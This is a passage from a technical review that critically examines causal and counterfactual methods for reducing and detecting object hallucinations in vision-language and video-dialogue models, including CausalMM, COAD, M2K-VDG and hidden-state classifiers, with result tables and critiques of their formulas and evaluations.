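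### Training a model to depend on the right region

Cao and colleagues first train a captioning model in the usual way, by minimizing the negative log-likelihood of human captions. They then continue for two more passes over the data with a combined loss:

loss = α × negative log-likelihood − (1 − α) × estimated effect

The estimated effect is either the total effect or the natural direct effect of the masked region on the phrase that names it. To reduce the loss, the model has to make "black poodle" more likely when the poodle is visible and less likely when the rectangle hides it. The counterfactual caption serves only as a prefix, so the model does not learn from any hallucinations in it.

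"Black poodle" has a position in the real caption but none in the new one. The method therefore averages its log-probability over every position in the new caption, including positions where no noun could follow. For the natural direct effect, both terms use the same positions, so the grammatical mismatch largely cancels out. For the total effect, only the masked-image term is averaged this way, so the estimate may be too large for reasons unrelated to the poodle.

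They tested the method on ClipCap, BLIP and BLIP2, three captioning models of different designs. BLIP2 is built around a large language model. The datasets were MSCOCO and Flickr30k Entities, whose annotations link phrases to image regions. They compared the method with two earlier ones: ObjL, which uses object labels to vary the training data, and ObjMLM, which hides whole object names in the text during training. The table gives the percentage of captions that name the masked phrase. The paper calls this percentage CHAIRₛ, although each caption is checked for only one known missing object.

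| Model and dataset | Plain | Total effect | Natural direct effect | ObjL | ObjMLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClipCap, Flickr30k | 20.45 | 19.78 | 19.64 | 21.18 | 25.37 |
| ClipCap, MSCOCO | 64.05 | 63.58 | 63.04 | 64.64 | 70.07 |
| BLIP, Flickr30k | 12.14 | 10.23 | 9.53 | 10.61 | 10.11 |
| BLIP, MSCOCO | 33.70 | 31.10 | 30.43 | 33.07 | 33.90 |
| BLIP2, Flickr30k | 8.01 | 7.61 | 7.51 | 8.02 | 8.12 |
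| BLIP2, MSCOCO | 30.28 | 29.60 | 29.26 | 30.26 | 34.84 |

Both versions improve on the plain model in every row, and the natural direct effect always does slightly better than the total effect. Most of the gains are small: with ClipCap, they are under one caption in a hundred on Flickr30k and about one in a hundred at best on MSCOCO. With BLIP on Flickr30k, ObjMLM beats the total-effect version, 10.11 to 10.23 (lower is better). On unmasked Flickr30k photographs, ClipCap with ObjL scores slightly higher than the natural-direct-effect version on BLEU-4, a measure of overlap with human captions (23.58 to 23.32). Even the best MSCOCO model still names the hidden object in 29 percent of cases.

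For ClipCap on Flickr30k, the listed weight on the causal term, 1 − α, is 0.001 for the total effect and 0.00000001 for the natural direct effect. Unless the smaller number is a misprint, that term can hardly have influenced training, and the gain may come from the extra passes over the data. The evidence that the causal term helps is better for BLIP2, where the hallucination rate generally fell as the term's weight rose.

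A test with biased training data shows the method's effect more clearly. Cao and colleagues trained BLIP on captions that mentioned men or boys about five times as often as women or girls, then tested it on 2,034 photographs of women or girls. BLIP called the person male 13.9 percent of the time when she was visible and 38.3 percent when she was masked and it could only guess. Total-effect training reduced the masked rate to 34.1 percent, and natural-direct-effect training reduced it to 34.3 percent. The rates with the person visible stayed close to the original, at 14.0 and 13.3 percent respectively.

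Training and testing both used black rectangles, so a model could learn something about the rectangles themselves. In one case, where the mask hid two women at a table, the plain BLIP model invented a cat and a bottle of wine, while both retrained versions described "a couple of black screens" on a counter. That caption is arguably correct for the masked picture, but describing masks is not a very useful skill. The effect carried over to a different test set, where an image generator had produced the altered pictures, but it was even smaller, with BLIP2's rate falling from 8.17 percent to 7.92 and 7.87 percent.

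### Three later graphs and a plain subtraction

Several later methods draw other causal graphs and use them to change what a model generates. They can all be compared with Visual Contrastive Decoding (VCD), which has no causal graph. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Modality Prior-Induced Hallucinations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, summarize its rule for ranking the next token:

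(1 + α) × logit with the real image − α × logit with a distorted image

A logit is the raw value that the model converts into a probability. The rule ranks tokens by their log-probability plus α times their counterfactual-effect score, so it promotes words that the image supports. If a causal graph is useful here, a method built on it should do something that this subtraction does not.

*Treble Counterfactual VLMs* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives the image and the text prompt two routes each to the answer, one through a fusion step, where the model combines them, and one that bypasses it. *Unveiling Cross Modality Bias in Visual Question Answering* (2023) describes the same layout in Counterfactual VQA, which chose among fixed answers and so had no prefix to consider. Li and colleagues hypothesize that hallucinations come from the routes that bypass fusion, whereas *See or Guess* aims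 to strengthen the direct effect of the image on a word. The two papers can both be right, because "direct" means "not through the prefix" in *See or Guess* and "not through fusion" in *Treble Counterfactual VLMs*.

The assumption that such bypass routes exist separately is hard to check in a network where image and text pass through the same layers. The formula doesn't isolate them either. Li and colleagues define the natural direct effect of the image as

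Y(t, v, F(t, v)) − Y(t, v*, F(t, v*))

where t is the text, v the image, v* the altered image and F the result of fusion. A natural direct effect would keep F(t, v*) in both terms. Here the fusion result changes along with the image, so the formula gives the total effect of the image for a fixed text.

The method works with the model's internal representations rather than its answers. For each of 50 images, it subtracts the average representation of randomly masked versions from that of the original, then extracts the main direction of the differences. It finds a similar direction for text by comparing true captions with hallucinated ones, and a third by comparing a black image with no image. During generation, it adds these directions to the model's representations. An earlier preprint by Li and colleagues reverses the image and text subtractions, yet adds the results in the same way and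 reports the same scores for LLaVA-1.5. Taken literally, the two versions push the model in opposite directions unless the code corrects the sign later, and the causal graph does not determine which version is correct.

The method scores well with older models. On POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture, it raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy in the hardest setting from 76.0 to 81.7 percent, compared with 77.3 for VCD. With the newer Qwen2.5-VL, it improved only slightly on the unmodified model's accuracy, from 83.4 to 83.8, while VCD is listed at 84.5. However, VCD's precision and recall imply an accuracy of about 83.1 on a test with equal numbers of yes and no answers, so the ranking is uncertain.

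Zhou and colleagues' method, CausalMM, intervenes on attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes at each layer. Their graph treats modality priors, the knowledge stored in the parameters of the visual encoder and the language model, as a confounder: a common cause of attention and output that makes the link between them misleading. The standard remedy is the back-door adjustment,

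P(output | do(attention)) = Σₘ P(output | attention, m) P(m)

where "do" marks an intervention and m runs over the possible values of the prior. This requires that m capture every common cause and that it vary. In a trained model the parameters are fixed, so there is only one m and nothing to average over. The listed arrows also omit any influence of the image tokens on the language model's attention, although that is one of the main ways in which such models use an image.

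The decoding rule replaces the attention weights with random, uniform, reversed or shuffled ones, and adds a multiple of the difference between the original and altered logits. It does not carry out the adjustment. The subtraction is the same as VCD's but with a different counterfactual. Because both runs share the same prefix, it also measures only a direct effect.

Altering the model's attention instead of the image may still be worthwhile. This leaves the photograph intact, although scrambled attention is probably as unfamiliar to the model as a blank or noisy picture. In the hardest POPE setting, averaged over three datasets, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy was 76.0 percent normally and 77.8 percent with VCD. Altering only the visual encoder's attention gave 78.6 percent, and altering the language model's as well gave 80.4 percent. AGLA, another decoding method in the same comparison, reached 81.1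 percent.

The confounder in Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Decoding for Hallucination-Resistant Multimodal Large Language Models*, is the model's belief about which objects are in the image. They call it z. It influences the words already written, x, and also the next word, y. Their analogy is a café where temperature affects sales of both hot drinks and ice cream, so that the two are correlated even if neither affects the other. In a caption, "knife" and "fork" may go together because a belief about cutlery lies behind both. Their method, COAD, replaces the model's own belief with the output of a separate object detector and computes

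P(y | S, do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | S, x, z) P(z | S)

with S the image. Because of the intervention on x, the detector's beliefs depend only on the image and not on what the caption has mentioned so far.

The formula helps only if z is uncertain given the image. Tan and colleagues argue that in a standard model the image alone determines z, since the visual encoder runs before any text is generated. In that case, conditioning on the image also fixes z, so no confounding remains for the intervention to remove. Feeding a prefix into the network is itself an intervention on x. Confounding is more plausible in the training data. People who write "knife" have usually seen a table setting, so a model learns to treat "knife" as evidence of a fork, even when it generated "knife" by mistake.

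Their one example of a false belief also suggests that the error starts with the image. They trained a simple classifier to read LLaVA's object beliefs from its internal states, and applied it to a picture that showed a skateboarder but no benches. The probability of "bench" was already high at some image tokens, before the model had written anything. This looks like a misperception. Blocking the influence of earlier words would not correct it, but a detector that finds no bench in the picture might.

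COAD also needs an assumption about fine-tuning. The pretrained model receives only the image and text, while a fine-tuned copy also receives the detector's list. Tan and colleagues assume that the fine-tuned model's probabilities are a mixture of the pretrained model's and those of a perfect oracle. Solving for the oracle gives

(1 + α) × fine-tuned probability − α × pretrained probability

which is again a weighted subtraction. They set α to 1.5 for captions and 0.1 for POPE. Under the mixture assumption, this makes the same fine-tuned model 40 percent oracle when it writes captions and 91 percent when it answers yes-or-no questions, so α is better understood as a tuning knob. They also found that subtracting logits worked better than subtracting probabilities, but the derivation holds only for probabilities.

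The ablations show where the improvement comes from. The figures are percentages on MSCOCO images, with LLaVA-1.5 as the base model.

| Version | Hallucinated objects (CHAIRᵢ) | Captions with a hallucination (CHAIRₛ) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9 | 29.6 |
| Fine-tuned with detector list, no subtraction | 5.4 | 10.8 |
| Fine-tuned without detector list, with subtraction | 6.9 | 18.1 |
| Full COAD | 3.4 | 5.3 |

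Fine-tuning with the detector's list accounts for 18.8 of the 24.3 points by which the share of faulty captions fell. The subtraction then halves the remaining share, from 10.8 to 5.3 percent. In the same study, VCD made captions slightly worse than the base model's, with 32.5 percent containing a hallucination, so the choice of what to compare in the subtraction matters a great deal. COAD contrasts a model that has reliable new information about the image with one that lacks it, while the distorted photograph used in VCD provides no such information. COAD's advantage comes from the object detector, however, and would be available without the causal graph. It also extends only to objects. The COAD caption of a pizza left out the invented knife and fork but said that a slice was missing, which may be wrong, according to the paper.

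Causal language is more useful when it leads to testable predictions. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) tests two explanations for why models answer "yes" too often, which a correlation between attention and errors could not separate. If the main cause is too little attention to the image, raising that attention should be the best fix. If the cause is wasted attention on the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's question), moving that attention to the image or the question should work better.

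*MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads* (2026) tests the effect of lowering and raising the share of visual, as opposed to textual, information inside the model. Lowering the share could induce hallucinations in answers that had been correct, and raising it could remove existing ones. On a benchmark of open-ended answers, LLaVA-1.5 scored 72.5 without intervention, 72.1 with the share set to 0.3, 75.2 at 0.6, and 74.8 at 0.7. The best setting for Qwen2.5-VL was 0.5. Reliance on the image therefore affects how often these models hallucinate, but increasing it stops helping beyond a certain point.

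## Counterfactual effect against perplexity in video dialogue

A model can also learn to use its input better if training gives extra weight to the words that most need that input. Liu and colleagues based their method, M2K-VDG, on this idea. They compared two versions on the same model and data, one choosing the words by perplexity and the other by counterfactual effect.

The task is to answer a question about a short video using the pictures, the sound and the earlier questions and answers. The main dataset, AVSD10, consists of conversations about videos of everyday indoor activities. *Audio Visual Scene-Aware Dialog Generation with Transformer-based Video Representations* (Yamazaki, Orihashi and colleagues, 2022) explains that one person asked ten questions about each video and another answered them. Each question in the test set has six reference answers, each from a different person.

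Liu and colleagues' model, VideoBART, extends the language model BART. Its encoder turns the video, sound and dialogue history into a numerical representation, which the decoder combines with the question to write the answer.

### Anchor tokens

Liu and colleagues fed a reference answer through several trained models and plotted the negative log-likelihood of each token, which they call perplexity. A few tokens were much harder to predict than the rest, and the hard tokens differed between models. They call these anchor tokens and describe them as both the most prone to hallucination and closely linked to the video, sound or history.

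Perplexity measures how hard a word is to predict, while the counterfactual effect is closer to measuring how much the word depends on the video. The two do not always go together. "Toward" may be hard to predict only because "to" would do just as well, and a word that depends entirely on the video may be easy to predict for a model that has the video.

The idea of weighting such tokens came from FocusL, a method for dialogue based on a written passage. In *Towards Faithful Dialogs via Focus Learning*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared the embedding of each response token with the average embedding of the passage, and gave more weight to tokens that were more similar. Liu and colleagues object that this treats the same tokens as anchors for every model. The method also can't be applied directly to pictures and sound, which have no words to compare.

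### From a score to a training weight

M2K-VDG first trains two models, p₁ with only the question as input and p₂ with all the inputs. It then scores each token of the reference answer in one of two ways. The perplexity weight is the token's negative log-likelihood under p₂, and the counterfactual weight is the absolute difference between its log-probabilities under p₁ and p₂.

Next, it divides each token's weight wₜ by the total for the answer and adds 1:

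final weightₜ = 1 + wₜ / (w₁ + … + w_T)

Finally, it trains a new model. At each step, it multiplies all the model's logits by the final weight, converts them into probabilities, and computes the usual loss, the negative log-likelihood of the reference token.

Suppose the question is what the man does next, and the reference answer is "he opens the fridge". With invented probabilities, the weights are:

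| Token | Probability with all inputs | Probability with question only | Counterfactual weight | Final | Perplexity weight | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| he | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.06 | 1.01 | 0.11 | 1.05 |
| opens | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.26 | 1.20 | 1.53 |
| the | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 1.01 | 0.05 | 1.02 |
| fridge | 0.40 | 0.02 | 3.00 | 1.71 | 0.92 | 1.40 |

Perplexity puts the most weight on "opens", where the model might equally have chosen "goes" or "walks". The counterfactual effect puts it on "fridge".

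Suppose the new model has only three candidates at the last step, with logits of 2 for "door", 1 for "fridge" and 0 for "window". Without a weight, "fridge" has a probability of 0.24 and the loss is 1.41. Multiplying the logits by 1.71 lowers the probability to 0.15 and raises the loss to 1.90. The gradient that pushes the "fridge" logit upward nearly doubles, from 0.76 to 1.46.

If "fridge" already has the highest logit and "door" the second highest, the same multiplication raises the probability of "fridge" from 0.67 to 0.82, and the gradient falls slightly, from 0.33 to 0.30. The extra weight therefore mostly affects tokens that the new model still gets wrong. The model doesn't use this weight when it answers new questions, because computing it requires a reference answer.

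The normalization also gives an answer that barely depends on the video as much extra weight as an answer full of visual detail, because the extra weight always adds up to 1. The token in a one-token answer gets a final weight of 2 whatever its score. This matters for MUSIC-AVQA, a dataset about musical performances in which every answer is one word. M2K-VDG did particularly well on its counting questions, with 78.1 percent accuracy on visual counting against 75.1 for the best earlier method. Liu and colleagues suggest that number words may have especially high anchor weights, but a number that is the whole answer has no other tokens to outweigh, except perhaps an end marker. They also report no result for an unweighted VideoBART on this dataset, so the gain may come from the model itself.

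### The case against perplexity

One of Liu and colleagues' two objections to perplexity is that it varies randomly between training runs, so different runs may pick different anchors. The subtraction, which they expect to remove this noise, removes only the part that the two models share. If the two log-probabilities vary equally from run to run, their difference is more stable than either one only when their correlation exceeds 0.5. The correlation may well be that high for two models of the same design trained on the same answers, but Liu and colleagues report no repeated runs. Without them, it is also hard to tell whether the differences in anchors between models, which motivated the method, reflect lasting weaknesses or training noise.

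Their other, stronger objection is that perplexity combines the effects of all the inputs, so a high value does not show whether the difficulty lies in the pictures, the sound, the history or the choice of words. The counterfactual weight can isolate one input. For example, if p₁ receives everything except the sound, the difference measures the sound's contribution.

They illustrate the advantage with the question "is it the last you see of him when he walks out of frame?" People had marked "yes" and "fridge" as the answer tokens that depend on multimodal knowledge. Perplexity picked out "him", "toward" and "fridge", while the counterfactual effect picked out "yes" and "fridge". "Yes" is a good test case because it can't be inferred from the question without the video. A model given the video may assign the word a high probability, and therefore a low perplexity. This is only one answer,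 though, and the human marks don't show which words a model would get wrong.

The counterfactual weight can miss words that perplexity catches. Shah, Geng and colleagues (2021), in *Audio-Visual Scene-Aware Dialog and Reasoning*, warn that models can learn common text patterns from this kind of data, such as answering "two people" when asked how many people are in a scene. Suppose there are three people, but the full model ignores the video and gives "three" a probability of 0.05, the same as the question-only model. The counterfactual weight of "three" is then zero, while its perplexity weight is 3.0. The counterfactual weight favors words for which the trained model already uses the video, so it misses words for which the model should use the video but doesn't. This risk is realistic because language models trained only on the questions and answers performed strongly in an earlier round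 of the competition, according to *The Eighth Dialog System Technology Challenge* (2019).

### Results on AVSD10

The scores in the next table measure overlap with the reference answers. BLEU-4 counts shared runs of up to four words, and CIDEr gives more credit for distinctive phrases. The counterfactual weights in the last three rows are based on part of the input.

| Source of the weights | BLEU-4 | CIDEr |
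|---|---|---|
| No weights | 0.384 | 0.987 |
| Perplexity | 0.388 | 1.002 |
| Counterfactual effect: video, sound and history | 0.398 | 1.020 |
| Counterfactual effect: history | 0.395 | 1.010 |
| Counterfactual effect: video and sound | 0.390 | 1.007 |
| Counterfactual effect: question | 0.393 | 1.002 |

The counterfactual weights raised BLEU-4 by more than three times as much as the perplexity weights did, and CIDEr by about twice as much. This may be because ordinary training already corrects low-probability tokens most strongly, so perplexity weights partly duplicate the effect of the loss.

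The differences are small enough that chance could affect the ranking. Yamazaki and colleagues compared single models with averages of four models that differed only in their random seed, on two earlier test sets of the same kind. For their newer video features, averaging changed BLEU-4 by at most 0.006 and CIDEr by at most 0.017. Perplexity weights raised the scores by 0.004 and 0.015, which is within that range, and counterfactual weights raised them by 0.014 and 0.033, which is outside it. However, averaging raised an older model's scores by as much as 0.038 and 0.139. These figures suggest that one run per setting is weak evidence for a ranking, although they do not measure the variation between runs of VideoBART.

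The question row is harder to explain. Liu and colleagues do not give a separate formula for it. They describe its gain as minimal and conclude that the method needs anchors based on multimodal knowledge. Its CIDEr gain is the smallest of the four counterfactual versions, but it scores higher on BLEU-4 than the version based on video and sound. Weights from the question alone produce nearly two thirds of the full method's BLEU-4 gain and almost half of its CIDEr gain.

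The best single source is the dialogue history, which contains earlier answers about the same video. A token may depend on this history because a person has already mentioned the object. A large counterfactual effect in M2K-VDG can therefore come from the dialogue text instead of the video or audio.

Much of the improvement may come from putting less relative weight on words like "he" and "the". A useful control would shuffle the weights among the content words of each answer and retrain the model. If the scores did not drop, the exact choice of anchor would matter little. Liu and colleagues did not report such a test.

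### Five backbones

Liu and colleagues also added the counterfactual weights to four other models.

| Model | BLEU-4 before | BLEU-4 after | CIDEr before | CIDEr after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV-trans | 0.247 | 0.276 | 0.566 | 0.629 |
| NLM | 0.298 | 0.376 | 0.804 | 0.964 |
| TSF | 0.385 | 0.389 | 0.957 | 0.957 |
| VideoGPT | 0.380 | 0.380 | 0.937 | 0.970 |
| VideoBART | 0.384 | 0.398 | 0.987 | 1.020 |

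The paper's claim that every model improved on every measure is not quite right. VideoGPT's BLEU-4 stayed the same. TSF, Yamazaki and colleagues' system, did slightly worse on four of the seven measures in the full comparison, and its CIDEr did not change.

For TSF, the comparison is unfair to M2K-VDG because the "before" figures come from an average of four models. Liu and colleagues present the weighted version as matching that ensemble, so if theirs is a single model, the weights may have helped. Any such gain is probably small, since Yamazaki and colleagues' results on the earlier test sets suggest that a single TSF model would have scored only a little lower than the ensemble.

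The comparison for AV-trans may overstate the benefit of the weights. The "before" figures match those that Shah and colleagues published for a baseline that chose the most probable word at each step. In their experiments on an earlier test set, tuning the model's settings raised CIDEr from 0.771 to 0.974, and adding beam search, which tracks several candidate answers at once, raised it to 0.998. Liu and colleagues list beam search among their settings. If they used it here too, part of AV-trans's gain came from beam search rather than the weights. The NLM figures also come from an earlier publication, so its large gain could have similar causes. The results for VideoBART and VideoGPT are more reliable because Liu and colleagues ran both versions of each model themselves.

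### The missing sign

Taking the absolute value does some harm in training, though less than in detection. Suppose a reference answer wrongly mentions a fridge, and the video lowers the word's probability from 0.40 to 0.02. The counterfactual weight is 3.0, the same as if the video had raised the probability from 0.02 to 0.40. Training then pushes the new model hard toward a word that the video contradicts.

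How often this happens depends on the data. In *Seeing the Image*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2024) had three people check 100 examples from each of two image datasets whose descriptions a language model had helped write. About half of the examples contained words that contradicted the picture. The answers in AVSD10 come from people who had watched the videos, so they may contain fewer such errors.

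Xiao and colleagues proposed CAL, a training method that keeps the sign of the counterfactual effect. It runs one model with and without the image, subtracts the token's logit without the image from its logit with the image, and limits the difference to between 1 and 5 to get the token's weight. A word that the image contradicts therefore gets the minimum weight. CAL then averages the weights of neighboring tokens. It improved most of their results on captioning, reading text in images and locating objects, but they describe its performance on POPE, a yes-or-no test for hallucinated objects, as only comparable.

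In *Decoupled Proxy Alignment*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested CAL on three language models and three datasets. CAL's average score was higher than that of ordinary training in five of the nine combinations and lower in four. Their own method, which weights tokens by a difference in probabilities, was better in all nine, but it also changes how the model learns the style of the captions. Keeping the sign therefore avoids one clear error but does not guarantee better training. Shen and colleagues later found that emphasizing image-supported tokens could increase hallucination.

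### Is it a total indirect effect?

Liu and colleagues call their score a total indirect effect. By their definition, measuring this effect means keeping the treatment fixed and changing only the mediator, to the value it would have had without the treatment. Their score keeps the question and removes the video, sound and history, so the question would have to be the treatment and the other inputs the mediator. But a question cannot change an existing video or the earlier conversation. The mediator would therefore have the same value with and without the question, and the total indirect effect would be zero.

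The same definition fits better in *Counterfactual VQA*, where the mediator is knowledge that the model computes from the image and the question together, so the question affects it. In M2K-VDG, K stands for the raw inputs. Even VideoBART's internal representation of them would not qualify as a mediator, because the question enters only afterward, in the decoder.

Without the absolute value, the score is closer to a controlled direct effect of the video, sound and history, with the question and reference prefix fixed. This is still an approximation, because the two probabilities come from separately trained models. The score's name doesn't affect training, but it could mislead anyone who wants to use the score for detection, because in a caption an indirect effect passes through the prefix, which forced decoding holds fixed.

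### Overlap with references and hallucination

Liu and colleagues interpret higher BLEU-4 and CIDEr scores as a sign of less hallucination. An answer that invents an object will usually match the references less well, but so will a correct answer in different words. *Audio-Visual Scene-Aware Dialog* (2019) avoids BLEU because of evidence that it agrees poorly with human judgment of dialogue, and instead has models choose among 100 candidate answers.

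In *Models See Hallucinations*, Liu and Wan (2023) had three graduate students mark factual errors in video captions from two datasets, with five captioning models for each. The share of correct words in a caption correlated only weakly with BLEU-4 (0.17 and 0.25 on the two datasets) and CIDEr (0.13 and 0.18). Rohrbach and colleagues found a similarly weak correlation for one image captioner, about 0.25 between CIDEr and the absence of hallucinated objects.

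These correlations are for individual captions, whereas Liu and colleagues compare averages for whole systems, which can be more informative. On Liu and Wan's cooking videos, CIDEr ranked the five models in the same order as the share of factually correct sentences. On their other dataset, however, the model with the lowest CIDEr had the second-highest share of correct sentences. A higher average CIDEr is some evidence of fewer errors, but the gaps between those models were much larger than the gap between the perplexity and counterfactual weights.

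FocusL shows that weighting can move the two kinds of measure in opposite directions. In one of Deng and colleagues' experiments, the weights raised word overlap with the source passage from 57.2 to 66.1, while BLEU fell from 11.89 to 11.65. Smoother weights raised BLEU to as much as 12.53 but reduced the overlap to about 61. A simple linear weight, the form closest to M2K-VDG's, raised the overlap only to 57.9. In human ratings of the responses, average faithfulness rose from 2.80 to 3.11 out of 5.

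Liu and colleagues report no human ratings of the answers. They show two conversations in which M2K-VDG used the sound or the pictures correctly. These illustrate the improvement but are little evidence of how common it is. The organizers of the competition behind AVSD10 showed that human evaluation is feasible by having people rate answers on the same test set. The organizers' baseline scored 2.85, TSF 3.57 and the human answers 3.96.

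### Detection remains untested

In the experiments, training with counterfactual weights produced answers closer to the references than training with perplexity weights did, at least in one model. The experiments don't test whether the score can find hallucinated tokens, because M2K-VDG scores only reference answers, which it assumes to be correct, and not the answers a model generates. A low probability for a reference token shows that the model would probably have written something else there, but not what it would have written or whether that would have been false.

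M2K-VDG uses the score to find reference tokens with a large effect, because they depend on the video, whereas a hallucination detector uses it to find generated tokens with a small effect, because the video may not support them. Success at the first task doesn't establish success at the second, because a misperceived object can have a large effect and a correct but predictable word can have a small one.

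The two trained models would make a direct test fairly easy. A researcher could have the full model answer the questions, run those answers through the question-only model by forced decoding, and keep the sign of the difference. People would then mark the false words, and comparing the two scores' AUROCs would show whether the counterfactual effect or perplexity detects those words better.

Liu and Wan's data suggests that such a test should cover actions and people as well as objects. Their annotators marked false words in 6,552 caption sentences, with fair to good agreement. In the videos of general activities, 38 percent of the errors they classified concerned actions and 26 percent concerned people, such as calling a man a woman. Only 20 percent concerned objects, so a test limited to objects would miss most errors in similar videos.

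## A classifier trained on hidden states with and without the image

M2K-VDG scored only reference answers. Sun, Atarashi and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, trained a classifier to find hallucinated tokens in captions generated by LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model from 2023. For each token, the classifier receives the whole change in LLaVA's internal representation between a run with the image and a run without it, rather than a single score.

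### After a sentence's opening words

The idea came partly from an observation about a single photograph, which LLaVA captioned by always choosing the most probable token. Sun and colleagues then fed the same caption through the model without the image and computed the Jensen-Shannon divergence at every token, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Many tokens had low values. The opening words of a sentence depended more on the image, while the rest followed mainly from the words before it.

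Larger samples give similar results to the single photograph, which is weak evidence on its own. *Steer Where It Matters* (2026) reports that most differences in log-probability are near zero and that a few tokens account for the large ones. *NoLan* (2026) averaged the Kullback-Leibler divergence, an asymmetric measure related to the Jensen-Shannon divergence, over LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers on a small benchmark. The average fell from 1.36 at the first token to 0.42 at the thirteenth, though unevenly (0.53 at the second and 0.97 at the third). According to *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding* (2024), after about 30 tokens the model behaves on average almost as if it had no image. These averages show that the image's influence fades over an answer, but they can't show whether it recovers at the start of each sentence, because sentences start at different positions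 in different answers.

Sun and colleagues conclude that language priors take over once the context is established. This is slightly overstated, because the prefix in both runs may already have contained information from the image.

Sun and colleagues also found that inaccurate passages were more common toward the end of captions in M-HalDetect, a dataset of 16,000 human-annotated captions from another model. They suggest that early errors lead to later ones, and that LLaVA follows a template learned in training. LLaVA starts with "This image features" and goes on to "In addition to", whether or not the picture has anything more to describe.

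They also asked LLaVA a separate yes-or-no question about each object it had named in 500 captions. It answered no about 10 percent of the time. The results of the object detectors described below tended to match these answers rather than the captions, so at least some of the false words were not misperceptions.

### How the detector works

A hidden state is the vector of numbers that a network computes for a token at a given layer. The model calculates its next-token probabilities from the final one. For each token of a finished or partial caption, the detector

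1. computes the final hidden state with the image,
2. computes it again without the image, keeping the words the same,
3. subtracts one from the other, and
4. passes the difference to a small neural network, which estimates the probability that the token is accurate.

The network has three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. Sun and colleagues trained five copies on different parts of the training data and averaged their outputs.

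Because a vector of differences has a direction as well as a size, this detector might distinguish tokens that a single score cannot. It could tell "dog" from "leash" in the invented dog caption if misread objects shift the hidden state in a recognizably different way, but it would need labeled examples to learn that difference.

Sun and colleagues produced the labels automatically. A language model, Llama-3.1-8B, lists the objects that a caption mentions, and three object detectors, YOLO-World, Grounding DINO and TagCLIP, look for them in the image. A formula then combines the three confidence values into a probability p that the object is there:

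log(p / (1 − p)) = −1.73 + 2.67 × YOLO-World + 1.61 × Grounding DINO + 2.27 × TagCLIP

If the three confidences are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, p is 0.83, and if all three are zero, it is still 0.15. Finally, the procedure spreads the object labels over the surrounding phrases and sentences, which produces 207,058 labeled tokens, 27 percent of them hallucinated. Spreading labels many words that CHAIR leaves unlabeled, but it can also label a true word as hallucinated because a word near it is false.

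The labels are fairly noisy. On a balanced sample from M-HalDetect, the three detectors together agreed with the human-derived labels for 74.5 percent of objects, compared with 72.2 percent for YOLO-World alone. Some of the disagreement arises because the human annotators marked passages for any kind of error, including a wrong color or position. Still, testing a classifier on automatic labels measures its agreement with the object detectors, so if they miss a small cup on a shelf, flagging "cup" as hallucinated counts as correct.

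### What each hidden state contributes

Sun and colleagues report F1 on the hallucinated class. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high. The classifier reached 0.638 with the hidden state from the run without the image, 0.661 with the state from the run with the image, and 0.717 with the difference between the two states. Flagging every token as hallucinated would give about 0.42.

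Surprisingly, a classifier without access to the image closes nearly three quarters of the gap between 0.42 and 0.717. This is probably because the hidden state without the image carries the word's position in the caption, and position alone is a useful predictor of hallucination. *CLOSE* (Wang and Lai, 2026) studied four models, including LLaVA-1.5-7B, and found that about 3 to 8 percent of object mentions were hallucinated in the first third of a caption and 21 to 41 percent in the last third. The hidden state also reflects the word itself and its context, so a classifier can learn that a handbag mentioned late in a caption of a restaurant scene is often invented.

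The gain from 0.638 to 0.717 is therefore a better measure of what the image comparison adds than 0.717 itself. The gain is real but moderate. The state with the image adds only 0.023, even though it contains whatever the model took from the picture. It also contains a great deal about the text, and a small network may struggle to separate the two. Subtracting the state without the image removes much of what the two states share.

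All three figures may be too high. The training, validation and test sets contain 124,234, 41,411 and 41,413 tokens, each within two tokens of an exact 60/20/20 split. Splitting by whole captions would rarely give such exact proportions, so Sun and colleagues probably split the tokens individually. In that case, words from the same sentence, with similar hidden states and often the same inherited label, ended up in both the training and test data. The classifier could then succeed partly by recognizing sentences it had already seen. It is hard to say which of the three inputs would benefit most.

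*HaloProbe* offers a way to stop a classifier from relying on position. It found that LLaVA-1.5-7B attends to the image more for correct objects than for hallucinated ones overall, but that at most individual positions it attends as much or more for hallucinated ones. The overall difference arises because correct objects come earlier, when attention to the image is higher. *HaloProbe* therefore trains its main classifier on data in which correct and hallucinated objects are equally common at each position and repetition count. Position then predicts nothing during training, so the classifier has to use the internal signals. A second model estimates how likely an object is to be correct from position and repetition alone, and the two probabilities are then combined. An equivalent test of hidden-state differences would show how well they distinguish correct from hallucinated words at the same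 point in a caption.

The final layer may not be the best one to read. Wang and Lai trained simple classifiers on labeled data at each layer and found that accuracy peaked around the middle of the network in all four models. For Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer model, the AUROC was 0.929 at layer 20 and 0.906 at the last layer, layer 36. Schwartz (2026), in *Team eye-be-am at SHROOM-Visions*, also chose a middle layer, but its correlation with human marks was only negligibly higher than a late layer's (0.372 against 0.371). Sun and colleagues probably lost a little performance by using the final layer.

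Wang and Lai also tested the hidden-state difference in newer models, in a reduced form. They measured how far a token's hidden state turns when a gray image replaces the real one:

1 − cos(state with the real image, state with the gray image)

This signal keeps the size of the change in angle but discards its direction, so it is closer to a counterfactual-effect score than to Sun and colleagues' input. Wang and Lai used it with three other signals to label training examples without human help. When it was the only signal, the resulting classifier had an AUROC of 0.875 for LLaVA-1.5-7B on MSCOCO, compared with 0.902 with all four. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on AMBER, another annotated image set, the AUROC was 0.635, compared with 0.832 with all four. Dependence on the image is informative in these models, but to widely varying degrees, and it isn't enough by itself.

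### Fewer hallucinations, less content

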